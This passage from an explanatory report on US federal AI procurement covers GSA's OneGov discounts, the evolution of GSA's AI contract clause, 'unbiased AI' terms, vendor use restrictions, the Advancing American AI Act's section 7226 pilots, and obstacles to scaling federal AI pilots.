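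Moving therefore saves the agency money only if leaving costs less than $2 million. If leaving costs $2.5 million, the agency would lose $0.5 million by moving, so it is locked in. If good portability terms reduce the cost of leaving to $0.4 million, the agency would save $1.6 million.

| Three-year cost | Leaving costs $2.5 million | Leaving costs $0.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| A throughout | $6.2 million | $6.2 million |
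| B throughout | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| A for one year, then B | $6.7 million | $4.6 million |

The vendors' three-year totals are almost equal, but they leave out the effect of portability terms. With those terms, A's low first-year price is a bargain, and the agency could pay up to $1.6 million extra for them and still do no worse than by staying with A. If the contract has neither portability terms nor a fixed price, A could raise its charge for the last two years to almost $6.5 million before the agency would save money by leaving.

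### The discounted OneGov agreements

Through its OneGov program, GSA negotiates government-wide deals directly with technology vendors. The program's early AI offers looked much like Vendor A's first year. Anthropic charged $1 per user, and Google still charges 47 cents per agency. OpenAI then switched to charging by consumption (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026), and Anthropic did the same in October (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

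One argument for these deals is that they save money. Robles (2026), in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*, reported in August that the program had saved more than $1.6 billion. That figure depends heavily on what agencies would otherwise have paid, but the discounts are real. GSA argues that consumption pricing "scales with actual use", and Anthropic's deal has no minimum purchase, which fits OMB's advice on pricing. Because GSA has deals with several rivals at once, an agency can also compare their models cheaply before choosing one. The program also includes a small business. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, described that contract's discounts on licences and pilots, which last until September 2028.

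Critics worry about what happens when introductory prices end. Wilkinson described agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". Google's offer expired on 15 November, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported the extension three days later. Such timing makes it hard for agencies to plan their budgets. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compared the offers to the "free" upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warned that such gifts are not really free.

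Consumption pricing avoids the sudden price increase at the end of a promotion, but it makes the bill hard to predict. Wilkinson cited the analyst firm Gartner, which blames vendors for being unclear about how they count and bill tokens, and Tracy Woo of Forrester, who warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. A percentage discount doesn't cap spending. If an agency's token use triples, it would still pay 1.8 times its original undiscounted bill with a 40% discount.

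The risk of lock-in depends on the use. Staff who draft emails with one chatbot can switch to another in an afternoon, so a 47-cent offer carries little risk. The benefits agency would face more risk if it built its claims process around one vendor's model, with hundreds of prompts tuned to it. The discount would then be worth taking only with good portability terms.

### GSA's AI clause, from first draft to October 2026

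GSA wrote its AI clause, 552.239-7001, for its government-wide contracts. An agency writing its own contract would have to copy the terms in.

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026. It covered AI that a contractor supplied to the government and AI that a contractor used to do the work. According to Jenner's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), it also banned foreign AI and gave the government ownership of its data and of custom developments. The government's licence would have been "irrevocable" and would have extended to "any lawful Government purpose", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined American AI by repeating M-25-22's phrase.

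GSA initially allowed two weeks for comments. It then extended the deadline to 3 April and delayed adding the clause to its contracts (GovWin, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

The second draft, issued on 17 June, covered only large language models. GSA withdrew the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and added protections for contractors. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed several, including a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties, a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, and protection for "Background Data", meaning material the contractor already had. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence and the switch from banning foreign AI to screening ownership for risk.

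Many vendors still objected. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) criticised the clause for covering too much by including any data "processed by a LLM". The software industry group BSA wanted GSA to limit the clause to model developers and exclude retrieval tools and knowledge bases. PSC thought the duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and feared that compliance costs would fall disproportionately on some firms. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

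GSA made the final clause effective on 19 October as a class deviation and planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts at their discretion. Will's account and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describe the main changes since June.

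| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's internal AI | Covered when used under the contract | Generally excluded |
| Duties passed to subcontractors | Depended on the firm's role, such as developer or integrator | Apply only to firms that handle government data |
| Suspension of a model | Until the vendor resolved performance problems | At any time |
| Political content | No embedding of "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |

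GSA's final clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into or comes out of it. If the claims tool used an older kind of classifier, M-25-22 would cover it but the clause would not.

Ownership depends largely on the contract's definitions. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, explained that the June draft treated everything the government submits and everything the model generates under the contract as Government Data. The final version excludes from outputs any underlying Background Data and third-party proprietary material, so if the claims tool quoted a vendor's medical handbook in its reasons, the vendor would still own the handbook. GSA also widened the definition of Background Data to include knowledge bases, which partly meets BSA's request.

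Another new definition covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its non-public activities. For example, it would cover a vendor's log showing a surge in disability claims from one region, even if the log didn't contain the claims themselves. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University had proposed a similar test. The definition is valuable because OMB's training ban mentions only inputs and outputs.

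GSA's clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking or browsing. Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. This requirement is narrower than M-24-18's old 72-hour rule on serious incidents, because a model can fail badly without anyone violating the clause.

Prime contractors don't have to pass down foreign-control requirements for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. The exemption doesn't cover open-weight models, which include many well-known "open" models. However, a developer who only publishes weights never handles government data, so it arguably isn't a subcontractor under the new definition. The prime contractor would then have to deal with the foreign-control requirement itself. Nvidia had argued over the summer that obligations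 "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA accepted this for subcontractors in general but only partly for open models.

GSA capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. On a $3 million order, the agency could recover at most $750,000. In the example above, that would leave the agency with at least $1.75 million of a $2.5 million exit cost, so the cap is another reason to secure portability at the start.

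### The "unbiased AI" terms

The cap also limits a sanction in Executive Order 14319, which OMB's M-26-04 implements. Contracts must make vendors pay decommissioning costs if an agency terminates because a vendor has not complied with the order's "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and has not fixed the problem within a reasonable time. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on unbiased AI in October 2026, which defense buyers need to read alongside OMB's.

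Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA made the duty stricter in June. GSA then removed most of it. The remaining wording closely follows the order's truth-seeking principle. Vendors must use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The explicit neutrality rule is gone, but M-26-04 still requires contract terms on both truth-seeking and neutrality, so an agency that relies on GSA's wording alone may not comply with the memo.

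Tillipman responded to the change with "Hallelujah" in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, and called the original requirement unworkable both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less room for "political weaponization", though an official could still use it to put pressure on a vendor. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but said she did not know what that phrase meant. This is also a practical problem for buyers, because an agency can't score "ideological content" consistently until it has written its own definition, whereas it can check a model's factual answers against a reference set.

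### Vendors' limits on government use

Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the political background to the withdrawn "any lawful Government purpose" licence. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on use for all lawful purposes and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found one such designation unconstitutional in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government is concerned that a private company could restrict a lawful public mission, while a vendor may reasonably refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe. Neither Will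 nor Wiley reports that GSA restored the broad licence in the final clause, so a vendor's restriction may well survive unless it conflicts with another term. A buyer should compare the vendor's acceptable use policy with every planned use before award, and get any exception in writing.

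## Piloting and scaling AI under section 7226

Most of the Act deals with policies and records, but in section 7226 Congress asked for working systems. OMB had to choose four new uses of AI and ensure that agencies piloted them. Each use had to support a modernisation project that links several separate internal and external data sources.

| Deadline | What OMB must do |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Name the four uses, after consulting the councils of agencies' information, data and finance chiefs |
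| 23 December 2023 | Ensure that the pilots begin; give three congressional committees a first briefing |
| 23 December 2025 | Establish an AI capability with six listed features in each pilot |
| Every year to 23 December 2027 | Brief the committees on activities and results |
| 23 December 2027 | None: the section expires |

OMB had only three months between the first two deadlines. VA officials told GAO that a new contract can take two years to award, so the pilots would have had to rely mainly on products agencies could already get. Congress seems to have expected this, since it wanted commercial AI that runs in secure cloud environments, leaves existing systems in place and needs little staff or training to build. Section 7226 provided no money. Although the section's title includes the word "scale", no agency has to expand a pilot or keep it running after 2027.

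The Act grew out of an earlier Senate bill, S. 1353. According to LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021), a Senate committee approved the bill in May 2021 but did not file its report, Senate Report 117-270, until 19 December 2022. President Biden signed the Act four days later. The report, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advancing American AI Act* (2023), is only seven pages long and accompanies S. 1353, not the defense law, so it would carry limited weight in a dispute over section 7226.

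The statute requires OMB to coordinate the pilots with the Treasury bureau that makes federal payments, the council of inspectors general and the committee that oversees pandemic relief spending. All three deal with payments or their misuse, which suggests that Congress was especially interested in fraud and error.

### What the pilots must cover

At least one pilot must come from each of two categories:

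- **Supply chains and logistics.** The Act's examples are predicting demand for food, predicting demand for medical supplies and equipment, and planning logistics for disasters.
- **Agency returns and mission problems.** Examples include managing an agency's portfolio, training staff, taking over laborious analyses, checking compliance with financial and grant rules, reducing fraud and improper payments, and measuring economic and social benefits.

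The second category is broad enough to fit almost any office work, so the requirement to link data sources is the stricter test. The benefits agency's claims tool would fail that test if it only read claims from one system, but it might pass if it also used VA medical records and Treasury payment data.

Each agency running a pilot must evaluate the risks and write a plan to reduce them. The plan must cover whether the system might not perform as designed, whether the training data is good and relevant, and how the agency trains, tests and modifies the system. It must also cover manipulation and misuse, including use on data very different from the training data. Agencies can easily overlook that last risk when they link records. For example, a fraud model trained on one agency's payments may flag another's normal payments because the second agency uses different codes. Congress did not require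 agencies to publish these plans or OMB to approve them.

### Linking records without pooling them

OMB must give priority to projects that would benefit from privacy-preserving techniques, and agencies must use such techniques "when feasible". The Act names three without defining them:

- **Differential privacy** adds random noise to results so that including or leaving out any one person's record barely changes what the agency is likely to publish.
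- **Federated learning** trains a shared model on separate datasets by having each owner train it locally and send back only the changes to the model.
- **Secure multiparty computation** uses cryptography to let several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data.

Suppose the benefits agency wants to find people who wrongly receive payments from both it and a second agency. With secure multiparty computation, the two agencies could learn who is on both payment lists without revealing anyone else on either list. They could also use federated learning to train a fraud model on both sets of payments, although the model updates can still reveal something about the records.

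Differential privacy would suit a public report on the number of double payments in each county. Under a fairly strict setting, one person's presence in the data could change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 1.1. A standard way to achieve this would raise or lower each count by an average of 10. That hardly matters in a county with 2,000 double payments, but it makes the figure useless in a county with six. The agency also could not use the altered counts to identify which payment to stop.

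None of these techniques gives an agency legal authority to link the records, because the pilots must still comply with existing privacy law. If an agency has pooled raw records instead of using these techniques, a reviewer should ask for its written reasons for finding them unfeasible.

### The six required features

By December 2025, each pilot had to contain an AI capability with six features. Congress set no numerical threshold for any of them.

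| Required feature | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|
| Solves data access problems and minimises manual data cleaning | Partly, by comparing staff hours before and after |
| Takes in data continuously and updates its models in near real time, where possible | Partly, from system logs, once the agency defines "near real time" |
| Organises data to give "predictive transparency for situational awareness" | No; an auditor could confirm only that charts or dashboards exist |
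| Is quick to configure for several applications and adapts automatically, where possible | Hardly; an auditor could time the set-up of a second application, but has no standard to apply |
| Enables agencies to share knowledge and collaborate | Partly, by asking whether another agency received usable documents or code |
| Preserves the government's rights to data and output, and protects sensitive personal information | Yes, from the contract, security records and privacy assessments |

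The list is vague, but its more serious gap is that none of the six features sets a standard for accuracy or savings. A pilot could have all six and still make poor predictions. OMB has to report results to Congress, but an agency that wants to know whether its pilot worked must choose its own measure, such as the value of improper payments it prevented.

### What OMB has done

It is unclear whether OMB carried out section 7226. OMB does not appear to have published a list of the four uses, but the Act did not require it to, and OMB can brief the committees privately. The lack of a public list is weak evidence that OMB did nothing.

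GAO has reviewed federal AI requirements several times but has not tested the one in section 7226. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) assessed 18 requirements drawn from rules that existed in April 2022, before the Act became law. Another GAO report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2024), found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined, but those came from Executive Order 14110.

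GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the six-feature capability and the yearly briefings among 94 current requirements, but does not assess compliance. Its list mentions "each of the four use case pilots", but that phrase comes from the statute and doesn't confirm that any pilot exists. The list omits the duties to name the uses and start the pilots, presumably because GAO included only requirements with ongoing or future deliverables. OMB declined to meet with GAO for the review and did not respond to its request for comments.

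Anyone who needs a firm answer will have to ask OMB or the committees for the names of the four uses and the dates of the briefings. The agencies' risk plans would be stronger evidence because they should describe actual systems. OMB's next briefing is due by 23 December 2026.

### Other ways to run a pilot

An agency can try out AI without using section 7226. The simplest option is to use a product it can already get, such as a model available on GSA's USAi platform or through a OneGov offer.

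Section 7227 makes it easier to try less familiar products by expanding a program for buying innovative commercial products, created by the defense law for fiscal year 2017. It raised the program's purchase limit from $10 million to $25 million and moved its end date from 2022 to 2027. An agency using the program issues a general call for solutions and chooses among the proposals, so it does not have to specify a product in advance. GSA and the Department of Homeland Security have both bought products this way.

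A new application of existing technology counts as "innovative," so an established language model could qualify if the agency used it in a new way. The claims tool, at about $6 million over three years, would have fit under the old limit. The higher limit matters more for projects that connect several agencies' systems.

Section 7227 also extended Homeland Security's power to fund prototypes through agreements outside the normal procurement rules, but only until 30 September 2024. A buyer there would need to check for a later extension before relying on it. The PREPARED for AI Act would have added two purchasing pilots, capped at $25 million and $10 million, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

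Agencies can also get money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which GSA and OMB run. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the fund has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, including $51 million for AI-related work. Agencies generally have to repay the money from later savings or appropriations, which is awkward for a pilot because the agency doesn't yet know whether it will save anything.

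### What the 2025 inventory shows

OMB's inventory of AI uses gives the broadest picture of federal pilots. It contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines four stages, but the published summaries don't give a count for each, so some of the figures below are estimates.

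| Stage | OMB's definition | Uses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | In development or acquisition | About 1,470 (estimate) |
| Pilot | In limited test use | About 400 to 700 (estimate) |
| Deployed | Actively authorized or in use | About 1,100 to 1,400 (estimate) |
| Retired | Reported the year before, since discontinued | About 325 |

The retired figure comes from FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, which puts the share at roughly 9%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government...* (2026) counts 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted. Subtracting both from the total gives the pre-deployment estimate. Brookings found that nearly 60% of uses with a known stage were in pilot or pre-deployment, which allows a rough split of the 1,818 between pilots and deployed uses. The estimates assume that almost every entry states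 its stage, and the ranges allow for uncertainty over whether Brookings included retired uses.

Sources also disagree on the growth rate. Government Executive reports a 105% increase from 1,757 uses in 2024, whereas Brookings reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Brookings also counts 41 agencies instead of 56. The count of 56 may include agencies that submitted a return but listed no individual uses.

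The number of AI uses an agency lists can depend heavily on reporting rules. NASA listed 390 in fiscal year 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the latest increase reflected more complete reporting of research and that actual use had not changed much.

Even a perfect inventory would not show whether OMB obeyed section 7226. OMB's reporting guidance cites sections 7224 and 7225 but not 7226, and it has no field for marking one of the four pilots. An entry for predicting medical supplies might match the Act's example even if OMB did not choose that use as a pilot. Agencies may also withhold some entries from the public, and the Defense Department doesn't report. Agencies have to list a retired use in only one later inventory, so a pilot that began in December 2023 and ended in 2024 could already have been dropped.

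The inventory is also a poor guide to how often pilots succeed. It is a yearly snapshot, and because many entries lack a consistent identifier, outsiders can't reliably follow a project from pilot to deployment. A large share of early-stage projects could mean that pilots are getting stuck or that agencies have started many new ones.

### Why pilots fail to scale

Money to expand a pilot often arrives late because agencies start preparing their budgets about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. If the benefits agency finished a successful pilot in April 2027, it might have to wait until October 2028 for new money to expand it. By then, a better model could have made the piloted one obsolete.

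Approvals take time as well. An authorization to operate is based on a security assessment done at one point in time, and a major change to the system usually requires another assessment. Connecting the claims tool to a second agency's records would probably count as a major change. Agencies also need OMB's advance approval for some surveys of the public. Getting that approval can take six to nine months, so a six-month pilot could end before the agency has permission to survey claimants about it.

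Few agencies have enough technical staff to take over a system once the pilot team leaves. Brookings found that just under 3% of more than 56,000 federal technical job listings since 2016 explicitly mentioned AI. Staff also need managers who will accept some risk, and several technologists who had scaled pilots stressed the importance of their supervisors' support. Brookings suggests that employees may be more reluctant to adopt AI because the Trump administration has linked it to job cuts.

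Contractors play a larger part in systems that reach full use. Where agencies gave details, in-house and contracted projects were about equally common before deployment, but contractors worked on 72% of deployed uses. Brookings notes that agencies may be able to build prototypes but not run them at scale. Alternatively, newer projects may rely more on growing in-house skills. Either way, an agency with an in-house prototype should budget for a vendor's help and for staff who can oversee the vendor.

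Brookings drew partly on interviews with technologists at eight agencies, so its findings are better evidence that these obstacles exist than of how many pilots each one stops. Some pilots, like VA's SoKAT, should stop because they aren't worth the cost. When a project links several agencies' data, as section 7226 requires, one agency may also pay for the system while another gets the savings. The agencies should agree before the pilot starts on who will pay for full operation, who will own the system, and what result would justify expanding it.
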